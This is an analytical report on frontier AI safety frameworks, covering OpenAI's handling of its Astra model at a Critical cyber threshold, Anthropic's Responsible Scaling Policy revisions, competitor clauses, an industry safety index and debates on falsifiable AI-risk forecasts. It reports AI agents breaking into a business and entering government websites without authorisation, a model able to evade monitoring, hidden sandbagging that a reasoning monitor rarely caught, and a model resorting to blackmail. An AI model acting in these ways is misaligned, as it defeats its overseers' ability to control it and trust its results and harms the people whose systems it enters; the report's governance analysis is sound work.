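| Stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the break-in | Break-in |
| Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Probably by 4 August | Mainly the break-in |
| Held back its largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI does not separate the two |
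| Paused Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | From 7 August | Threshold |
| Monitored all use of Astra with tools, beyond training and evaluation | From 7 August | Threshold |
| Limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities | At release | Threshold |

A company with no framework might well have taken the first two steps after its models had broken into another business. The steps that followed from the threshold were narrower and applied specifically to Astra. Even so, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

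### Did OpenAI halt development?

At the Critical level, the framework calls for OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified a Critical standard, but the company did not stop all work on Astra. On 18 August, some of Astra's training and evaluation was still running because that work already met the new requirements. The large run that restarted ten days later was for future versions of Astra. The framework does not specify whether "development" means work on the Critical model itself or any work that would produce a stronger one, but OpenAI continued some of both.

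OpenAI can reply that Astra was not officially Critical until 1 September. If a model only "appears likely" to cross a threshold, the framework requires the company to start working on safeguards, and OpenAI did more than that. But OpenAI announced the Critical designation and declared the safeguards good enough for release at the same time, so it never described the model as Critical while its safeguards were unfinished. The framework would allow a company to avoid ever halting by delaying the designation until its safeguards are ready. Nothing OpenAI published suggests that it delayed for this reason, and it was collecting evidence in the meantime. Anthropic's 2025 rule avoids this problem by requiring the company to act until it has ruled out the threshold, so the company gains nothing by postponing its decision.

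OpenAI could also argue that it had specified new security requirements by mid-August, and that this was enough to end any halt. Its posts describe these measures in general terms, such as stronger isolation of risky jobs and continuous testing of the barriers around them. But none of the announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September contains a Critical standard, meaning a list of requirements that somebody could check Astra or the next Critical model against. The framework requires OpenAI only to have "specified" the standard, not to publish it, so the omission does not prove a breach. Without a published standard, though, outsiders cannot tell whether or when OpenAI met the condition for resuming work.

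The obvious place for such a standard is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on legal requirements, leaves the company's own approach to the most serious risks to the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had still not finished its expected update of the Preparedness Framework on 18 August, when Astra was already under suspicion.

### What outsiders could check

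OpenAI's leadership decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, on the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group. Both relied on an internal report, which OpenAI summarises in the system card. It is less clear who decided to slow Astra down in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI broke up that team in July and divided its work among senior staff, with separate owners for biology and cybersecurity. The article adds that the timing does not prove any connection.

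Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra before release and found that it solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of its attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Since the Critical definition is about hardened targets, these results alone would not have settled whether Astra met it. OpenAI relied on its own experts' findings, which led it to a more cautious conclusion than the outside evidence required. It withheld the names of the products its experts attacked because the flaws might not yet be fixed.

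The evidence on safeguards is harder to judge. Four private firms tried to defeat them with more access than an ordinary user has, and none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra by itself, without OpenAI's further layers of protection, refused 91.5 percent of cyber requests that attackers had disguised to get past its training, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework calls for a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard, but the system card does not give the refusal rate below which OpenAI would have delayed the release.

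Some of the published findings were unwelcome to OpenAI. Its monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and OpenAI reported that this reasoning was a less reliable guide to Astra's behaviour than to GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time, could not finish testing Astra as an agent, and made no claim about how well monitoring works overall.

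Astra scored below the indicative thresholds on all four tests for Critical biology, but this is evidence of inability only if the model was trying. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test and hide the fact, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught it less than 11 percent of the time on one set of questions. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect a model that chose to do this. Three of the four biology tests were also new, and OpenAI called their thresholds preliminary. It had consulted 14 outside experts about those thresholds, but it published them together with Astra's scores, so readers cannot check whether the scores influenced them.

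### Did the commitment work?

People who think it did can point out that OpenAI announced an awkward finding within a day, before it was certain and before anyone outside had the evidence. It also accepted delays and extra costs while preparing to go public. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that a pause should last long enough to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed length of time. By that measure, 27 days might be plenty if the company did the work. The framework also gave critics a definite question to ask in July, which was whether the models that broke into Hugging Face were Critical.

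Those who think it failed can reply that OpenAI left that question unanswered when it mattered. It then kept developing Astra under requirements it wrote itself, and judged its own compliance. Stelling and colleagues had warned in 2025 that developers keep discretion at the decisive moments, and that outsiders have little basis for judging them without more specific commitments or independent oversight. Rivals did not stop either. Four days before OpenAI disclosed its training pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

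The record supports the favourable reading of the warning and the critical reading of the halt. The threshold probably led OpenAI to disclose its doubts and restrict work on Astra on 7 August, since the break-in had happened weeks earlier and did not involve Astra. But it is hard to think of anything OpenAI could have done with Astra in August that would clearly have broken the halt clause, other than continuing with no new security requirements.

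### The September pause

OpenAI stopped work again within weeks of releasing Astra, pausing training of its most advanced models in late September. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that it did so after disclosing cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Outsiders could hardly check this condition, because OpenAI did not specify a safeguard, a test or anyone outside the company who had to agree. It could have resumed training after two days and said it was confident.

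On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which went further by arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If a company published this documentation for each run, outsiders could at least see that it existed and criticise the argument. However, OpenAI presented its proposals as initial guidelines and described full safety cases as an aspiration.

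On the same day, OpenAI held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and explained that it had become more persistent at completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Both this delay and the September pause began with concerns about what the models tended to do, not with a capability evaluation. The thresholds in OpenAI's framework are mostly about what models are able to do, and a model can stay below every capability threshold and still ignore its instructions too often to be safe to release. An if-then commitment that covers this needs a trigger based on behaviour, such as a preregistered maximum rate of unauthorised actions in a fixed set of tests.

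## How can a justified revision be told from an abandoned commitment?

A company that doesn't want to halt at a threshold can rewrite its framework before a model gets there. It can then keep every promise in the current version while doing what an earlier version ruled out. But some rewrites correct real mistakes, as Anthropic probably did when it stopped making its teams test every three months. Five questions help to tell the two apart:

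1. Did the company write down the revision condition beforehand? If it did, critics can check whether the condition has been met. A general right to make changes doesn't count, because it fits any change.
2. Did new evidence bear on the reason for the rule? Learning that a rule is expensive does not show that the danger behind it has shrunk.
3. Did the company make the change before the rule began to bind? A company that already knows which model the rule will hold back has a motive to find fault with it.
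4. Does the new version still forbid something? Lakatos asked whether a revised theory makes new predictions, and a revised policy should likewise leave the company some way to be caught breaking it.
5. Did anyone outside the company confirm the grounds?

A company can do badly on all five and still be right, since people sometimes notice a real mistake the week before a release. But readers then have to trust the company much more.

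### A footnote, eight days before Claude 4

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing its Claude 4 models, Anthropic amended a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's ASL-3 security standard, which was about to apply to Claude Opus 4, required the company to protect the model's weights from theft. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded theft by sophisticated insiders and theft by insiders whom a state had compromised. The previous version had explicitly excluded only theft by insiders who were both sophisticated and compromised by a state.

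Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave its reasons in the changelog. For weapons, the standard was meant to prevent large numbers of people from using a model without its safeguards. Anthropic argued that a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on almost any question) was more likely to allow this than theft of the weights. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so employee theft made little difference to the risk.

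This argument bears on the reason for the rule, but it isn't new evidence, and Anthropic could have made it when it rewrote the standard in October 2024. A company can often block a jailbreak once it finds out about it, but one employee who put the weights online would permanently give everyone an unguarded copy. The argument therefore depends on the chance that any one of those few employees would do this, and Anthropic didn't estimate that chance in its explanation.

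The amended standard still required protection against outside attackers and less sophisticated insiders, so it did forbid something. The change does badly on the other questions, because Anthropic had named no condition for narrowing the standard, cited no outside review, and made the change when the rule was about to take effect. Anthropic may have been right about jailbreaks, but readers can't tell whether it changed the footnote for that reason or because it could not have met the old standard by release day.

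### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, has a section on marginal risk, the risk a company's model adds to existing risk. It allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires for a dangerous capability if OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another developer has produced a model with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

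OpenAI did well on timing. It added the clause three months before it first treated a model as High in biology, and wrote at the time that none of its models had yet been capable enough to pose severe risks. But because the clause anticipated a hypothetical rival, OpenAI had no particular release to cite as evidence.

The clause also sets a fairly good condition for future revisions. OpenAI would break it by relaxing its safeguards silently, or by letting them fall below the rival's. But OpenAI decides whether the confirmation is rigorous and whether the added risk is meaningful, and no outsider has to agree.

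Another problem with the test of added risk is that small additions accumulate. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 percent, and a careless rival's release raises it to 5 percent. If OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards and raises the chance to 5.2 percent, it can fairly say that it has added little. If four other companies reason the same way, the five together add a full percentage point, as much as the original risk, and none has broken its rule. A company could avoid this by measuring the increase from a fixed starting point, such as the risk on the day the rival released its model, and counting what every company has added since.

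### What Anthropic removed and added in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) went much further. It removed the company's earlier "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under that commitment, Anthropic would have had to pause if the safeguards for the next level of capability weren't ready in time, regardless of what its rivals did. The company now commits unconditionally only to measures it expects to achieve whatever others do, and lists stricter ones as recommendations for the whole industry.

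Anthropic also dropped some specific requirements. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights is now only an industry recommendation. The company also removed a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, along with its promise to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of such models. It did not lower any safeguard already in place.

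In return, Anthropic added four things:

- Risk Reports, every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If its argument depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a say in choosing the board, must both approve the report.
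- A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals on which it grades itself. It can miss a goal without having to delay a model.
- External review of a Risk Report, if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information.
- Commitments that depend on competitors, which require it to delay development in certain circumstances.

The Roadmap goals can be quite specific. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records Anthropic's goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic reported success in October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties run between April and September. It could have publicly missed this goal, although it assessed the result itself. Anthropic also promises to "strive to avoid" making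 goals easier simply because it can't achieve them. This is only part of a revision condition, because it rules out one reason for changing a goal without saying which reasons would be acceptable.

### The argument for dropping the pause

Anthropic mainly argues that the public is exposed to the combined risk from all developers, so a careful developer that stops alone may only let less careful ones take the lead. In its view, the careful developer would also lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

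A company that pauses alone makes the world safer if its own models would have added more risk than everyone else will add because of its absence. Anthropic's old policy required a pause only when the company could not keep the risk from its models acceptably low, which is when that risk is large. The argument that pausing alone would make the world more dangerous therefore works only if the extra risk from everyone else would be even larger at that moment. This could be true, but version 3.0 contains no estimate of either risk. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

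Anthropic gave three further reasons when it announced the change. Evaluations had left it uncertain whether models had crossed thresholds, so it could make only a weak public case that others should act. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. Finally, one company might be unable to implement some of the higher-level safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that the security needed to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

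Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, led the rewrite and defends it on different grounds. He thinks hard commitments distorted the company's safety work. He credits the old policy with getting many departments to cooperate on making the models resistant to jailbreaks, which was difficult but achievable. But the higher levels seemed to require protection against state attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models might reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the protection ready by then without something like a pause of several years. Staff therefore had a reason to argue that models were below the threshold, and to plan for an unattainable standard instead of doing the most useful work they could.

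This is plausible, and it points to a risk of stricter promises. A company is less likely to admit that it has crossed a line if the admission would be ruinous. Anthropic did act in May 2025 when it was unsure whether a model had crossed the line, but the safeguards it had to apply then were manageable. Still, dropping the consequence is only one way to deal with a company's bias in judging itself. Anthropic could instead have let somebody outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the line.

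Karnofsky accepts that stopping unilaterally might sometimes be right, and says he has a private document describing the circumstances. He has not turned it into a commitment because he doubts that anyone can specify those circumstances well enough in advance. Anthropic could still publish a dated list of them as non-binding guidance. If the circumstances arose, readers could then ask why Anthropic had carried on.

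### Was the old promise ever unconditional?

Karnofsky also argues that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy and warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Earlier versions of the policy partly support him. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024, the company widened this exception to cover any rival that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If it used the exception, it would make the case for regulation to the US government.

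The critics reply that Anthropic did not present the policy this way. Its opening sentence promised not to train or deploy dangerous models, and the exception was in a footnote. One critic recalls more than a dozen occasions when employees said the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Others say that people chose jobs because of it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but holds that it broke promises people had relied on and so made future cooperation harder. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that the pledge was unconditional, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

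Both sides are partly right about the text. Anthropic stated an exception in a 2024 footnote but did not use it. To invoke it, Anthropic would have had to identify a rival that was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Instead, it used its general right to rewrite the policy, which required no such finding.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not honour, or to evade it by arguing that each increase in risk was small. They also think Risk Reports make Anthropic's decisions more transparent, particularly about models it uses only internally. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports. They wanted more promises that Anthropic could keep on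 its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals. They also wanted it to advocate more strongly for regulation, since its own argument implies that voluntary action will fail.

Their preference for honesty is reasonable, but Anthropic could also have kept the pause as the default and rewritten the footnote so that outsiders could tell when the exception applied.

| Question | Anthropic 2.2: insiders | OpenAI: marginal risk | Anthropic 3.0: pause |
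|---|---|---|---|
| Condition written beforehand? | No | No, but the clause is itself a condition for later changes | An exception existed, but Anthropic did not invoke it |
| New evidence about the reason for the rule? | An argument, no new evidence | None; it provides for a future rival | Some, about whether the rule could work, but none that the danger was smaller |
| Changed before the rule began to bind? | Only by days | Yes, by about three months | Yes, though one threshold was already hard to rule out |
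| Still forbids something? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but mostly failures of procedure |
| Outside confirmation? | None cited | None required | None beforehand; some outside analysts later agreed |

Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the entry-level researcher threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 then removed that threshold. Anthropic had already started publishing reports on the danger of sabotage by its models, which covered some of the same ground, so it did not entirely avoid the work the threshold would have required.

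Overall, version 3.0 replaced the commitment to pause rather than revising it on terms set in advance. Anthropic would still break the new policy if it published no Risk Report for seven months, or abandoned its existing safeguards against biological weapons. But it could release a model it had concluded was highly dangerous if it explained its decision and obtained the necessary approvals, unless one of the competitor commitments applied.

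### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times, most recently as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and publishes a changelog and a redline (a marked-up comparison with the previous text) for each revision. Its list of versions has no redline for 3.0, so readers had to compare that version with the previous one themselves.

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
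|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Defines the research threshold by the growth of AI capabilities, not by researchers' productivity; states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it; changes how it uses internal feedback on Risk Reports | Mostly clarification, but rules out the reading of the threshold that would be easier to reach |
| 3.2, 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers; requires regular briefings for the Trust | Tighter |
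| 3.3, 26 May | For new biological and chemical weapons, a model must be able to stand in for a scarce expert, not just help significantly; the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19, not far beyond it | Harder to reach on ability, easier on damage |
| 3.4, 8 July | Steady progress no longer counts towards the research threshold; at least 200 employees see unredacted Risk Reports, instead of all regular-clearance staff; Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Mixed |

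Not all of these changes weaken the commitments, and those in 3.2 gave people outside management new powers. The July change to the research threshold is more awkward. It took effect a week before 15 July, the date of the models METR later reviewed, and METR still found it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, which would have been unlikely if it had redefined the threshold to avoid ever reaching it. Zinner notes that Anthropic based that decision on future models, only a day after saying that its newest released model probably had not crossed the threshold.

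Anthropic has since used the freedom to pause that it set out in version 3.1. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. This supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can act without being bound to. But the old commitment covered training as well as release, and version 3.4 contains no condition for ending a voluntary pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he still calls a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders could hold Anthropic to this only if they knew what evidence would convince it.

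### When each company waits for the other

A competitor clause is a revision condition that depends on evidence of another company's behaviour. Anthropic has two that can require it to delay development, both for models past the automated-research threshold. The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before continuing development, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall protection.

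This leaves out the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Suppose four rivals all have excellent safeguards, and Anthropic has an 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each, independently of the others. It would have strong evidence about all four only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). The other 59 percent of the time, the second clause would not apply, even though every rival had excellent safeguards.

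Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic has reversed its starting point. It used to begin with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it begins with a lower standard and raises it if rivals are careful or far behind. The two rules differ most when nobody knows what the rival is doing:

| What a company knows about its rival | "Strict unless the rival is shown to be careless" | "Strict only if the rival is shown to be careful" |
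|---|---|---|
| Shown to be careful | Must be strict | Must be strict |
| Not known | Must be strict | May relax |
| Shown to be careless | May relax | May relax |

If two companies adopt the rule on the right and neither can see the other's internal practices, both may relax without breaking their word, even though each would have been strict if it had known that the other was. Both could also stay strict under this rule, but only if each already had evidence about the other, and neither has promised to go first.

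The rule on the left is safer, but it also fails if a forecast is enough to trigger the exception. Under Anthropic's 2024 footnote, the exception only required a rival to be on track to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Two companies with that clause could each predict that the other would pass the threshold without equivalent safeguards, relax their own safeguards in response, and so make both predictions come true.

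Karnofsky describes the current clauses as a signal of intentions rather than a solution to this problem. He opposes a promise to pause whenever evidence about rivals is missing, because it could commit Anthropic to a large sacrifice that nobody thinks is a good idea. This is a real drawback, but the opposite rule, which lets a developer continue when that evidence is missing, would excuse every developer from pausing as long as rivals kept their work secret.

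Outsiders can check a competitor clause if it depends on a public event and somebody other than the company confirms it. The invented company from the start of this report, which promised not to release a network-breaking model, could write:

> We may relax this line if the outside laboratory confirms that a rival's publicly available model has taken control of one of the replica networks, and the rival does not publish a successful outside test of its safeguards within 30 days. Our safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's in the laboratory's tests. The exception ends after 90 days unless the laboratory repeats its finding.

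If two companies both had this clause, they could not both relax their commitments based on a rumour. One of them would have to release a dangerous model first, and everyone would know which company had done so.

### The charge against four companies

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of having weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approached red lines. The index's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

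Seven researchers and governance experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public material collected up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators within an area, and the institute averaged their grades but did not publish the individual ones.

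| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights. Reviewers less worried about catastrophe might have given higher grades, but whether a company has removed a pledge doesn't depend on their opinions.

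The charge does combine different kinds of change. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, whereas OpenAI kept the instruction to halt at its Critical thresholds and added an exception. In its main recommendations, the institute asks Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their pause commitments, but does not ask this of OpenAI or Meta. Anthropic made the largest retreat and still received the best grade for its safety framework. This was possible because the reviewers graded companies against absolute standards, not by how much their commitments had changed.

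The institute found the same weakness in newer calls for a joint pause. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on verifiable terms. Nobody had offered to go first or settled what would start the pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also bars these developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks.

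This gives the public a dated text and a stated reason, but the law does not require the company to have named a revision condition, to cite new evidence or to obtain outside agreement. A company could change its framework the week before a release and publish its reasons three weeks after the release, citing a rival that was catching up.

The rule may also not cover the documents that matter most. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. If the California law applies only to that framework, it doesn't require Anthropic to justify changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, although Anthropic published a long justification for version 3.0. Legislators could close both gaps by covering every public safety framework and requiring the justification before a change takes effect, while outsiders still have time to dispute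 it.

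## Can warnings of AI catastrophe say what would prove them wrong?

California can make a company publish its safety framework and explain any changes, but nobody can require anything similar of researchers who predict that AI will kill everyone, or of those who dismiss the idea. Yet some of the red lines that campaigners want governments to draw, such as the ban proposed in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, rest largely on forecasts of catastrophe. The starkest is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will kill every human on Earth if anyone builds it with methods like today's.

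Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that this forecast makes no prediction that can be tested before the disaster. They have a stake in the answer, because they founded the AI company Mechanize and say that critics accuse their work of endangering the world, but their argument should still be judged on its merits.

### The charge

It runs roughly as follows:

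1. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that AIs trained with methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours. Once these AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.
2. This is a claim about what existing training methods produce, so existing models should provide evidence about it.
3. Nobody has to produce an unfriendly superintelligence to support the claim. But a forecast is credible only if it follows from a theory with evidence behind it, and this theory could get such evidence by predicting something about earlier systems.
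4. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to the good behaviour of today's chatbots. They say that developers trained the chatbots over and over to sound friendly, so friendliness reveals little about their motives.
5. The pair did not predict that language models would be so easy to make friendly, and afterwards argued that their theory had been compatible with this all along.
6. Their theory therefore explains results only after the fact, which makes it "functionally unfalsifiable".

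The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because it can be reasonable to treat good behaviour as weak evidence and bad behaviour as strong evidence. Suppose a model would pass a certain test 98 percent of the time if it had alien motives and 99.5 percent of the time if it didn't. A pass lowers the odds of alien motives by only 1.5 percent, while a failure quadruples them (2 ÷ 0.5). This is consistent with the conservation of expected evidence, since failures are rare. But Yudkowsky and Soares can't ignore the passes, because a hundred independent ones would cut the odds by more than three quarters. Millions of conversations with a few similar models are far from independent, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent passes would be.

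Barnett and colleagues' explanation of AI misbehaviour is also hard to prove wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases in an online appendix, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". The critics answer that such behaviour is rare and distinctly human, since Hitler was a human being. But they never say what behaviour would count as alien, and people have done almost everything, so a theory of "human drives" can accommodate nearly any misbehaviour, much as Adler's psychology could explain both a man trying to drown a child and a man trying to save one. The critics also set aside the strange things models do when attackers feed them exotic inputs, because they see no reason to think a superintelligence would face inputs chosen that way.

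### Testing the premises

One reader who replied to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that logical arguments are evidence too, and that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. A one-off event can certainly be forecast in this way. Engineers can warn that a bridge will collapse by testing its steel, without waiting for this particular bridge to fall. The case for catastrophe has premises that people can test separately:

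| Premise | What would count against it before any catastrophe |
|---|---|
| AI will become far more capable than people | Progress stalls for years despite much more computing power |
| Training doesn't reliably produce the goals developers want | Researchers repeatedly predict, from a model's training, how it will behave in unfamiliar situations |
| Capable AIs will seek resources and resist shutdown, whatever their goals | Stronger agents accept shutdown at least as readily as weaker ones |
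| Safety methods that work on weak AIs will fail on AIs that can overpower people | Fixes keep working in each new and much more capable generation |

Some disagreements don't fit such a table. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk, sorts the premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. An experiment can't settle the definitional or moral premises.

The last premise in the table is the hardest to test. Yudkowsky and Soares think that engineers can try out their ideas only before an AI is able to kill everyone, and that the ideas must then work the first time they are needed. If so, good results on weaker models are little evidence that the ideas will work on an AI that could kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues reply that AIs will pass through intermediate stages. They compare AIs at these stages to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but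 which can't take over the world either, and they expect people to find and correct problems during these stages.

Testers can partly check these warnings by seeing whether fixes that work on one generation of models still work on the next. GPT-6.1 Astra offers some evidence for both sides, since the model had become more persistent in ways that worried OpenAI, but the company noticed and held it back. This kind of check can't test whether fixes would survive the final step to a model that could overpower its makers.

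So the reply about premises answers critics who demand that the catastrophe itself be tested in advance, but Barnett and colleagues explicitly don't demand that. It answers their charge only when worried researchers name the tests and accept the results. The reply also limits how confident those researchers can be. Someone who gives each of the four premises a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a 66 percent chance that all four hold (0.9⁴), well short of the certainty in the book's title.

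Yudkowsky has also argued that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. A beginner playing a chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict the moves. But that confidence comes from thousands of games that beginners have already lost, and there is no such record for superintelligence.

### When both theories predict the same thing

Other defenders of the warnings say that falsifiability is relative. If a worried researcher and a sceptic both expect AI agents to become steadily more capable, and disagree only about whether this ends in catastrophe, then nothing they see before then favours either view, and the sceptic's is as untested as the researcher's. Those who warned about AI did make risky predictions compared with people who thought human-level AI was centuries away, and those predictions have done well, but they aren't evidence against a sceptic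 who expected the same progress.

This is correct, so being unfalsifiable is a poor reason to think the warning false. But evidence that can't distinguish between two theories doesn't justify great confidence in either. The two claims may also differ in how easily they can be disproved, since a catastrophe could disprove "AI will never kill everyone" at any time, but no number of years without one would disprove "AI will one day kill everyone".

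Putting a date on the warning removes much of this difference. Suppose someone estimates a 50 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years, spread evenly over that period. After five years without a catastrophe, their estimate for the remaining five should have fallen to 33 percent (25 ÷ 75). If they think the danger starts only when AI reaches a certain capability, they can count the ten years from then, provided they define the capability beforehand.

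Another reply is that sceptics rarely say what would alarm them. This is a fair complaint about Barnett and colleagues, who call the six cases rare without saying how common they would have to be to cause alarm. But the sceptics' vagueness doesn't make the warning more precise. Some sceptics do make claims that could be proved wrong. In the same forum discussion, one offered to bet up to $10,000 against AI arriving soon or having the effects people expect of it. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so such bets have to be about earlier events.

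### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, looked for such events in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, and the other two were experts. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists, recommended partly by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

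The participants all estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. In that time, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the political response to AI that spring. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

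The participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates, and turned the best into forecasts. Almost all were due to be settled by 2030. In the table, "risk" is the estimated chance of catastrophe by 2100. Each figure is a separate median, so the rows may not average to a group's overall estimate.

| Question | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no | Worried: chance of yes | Worried: risk if yes / if no |
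|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will METR or a similar group conclude that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown? | 1% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
| Will developers try to disable or destroy a costly model that has sought power? | 5% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 30% | 30% / 17.8% |
| Will AI solve one of certain famous mathematical problems? | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% | 10% | 20% / 23.8% |
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk at 5% or more? | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
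| Will three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates? | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |

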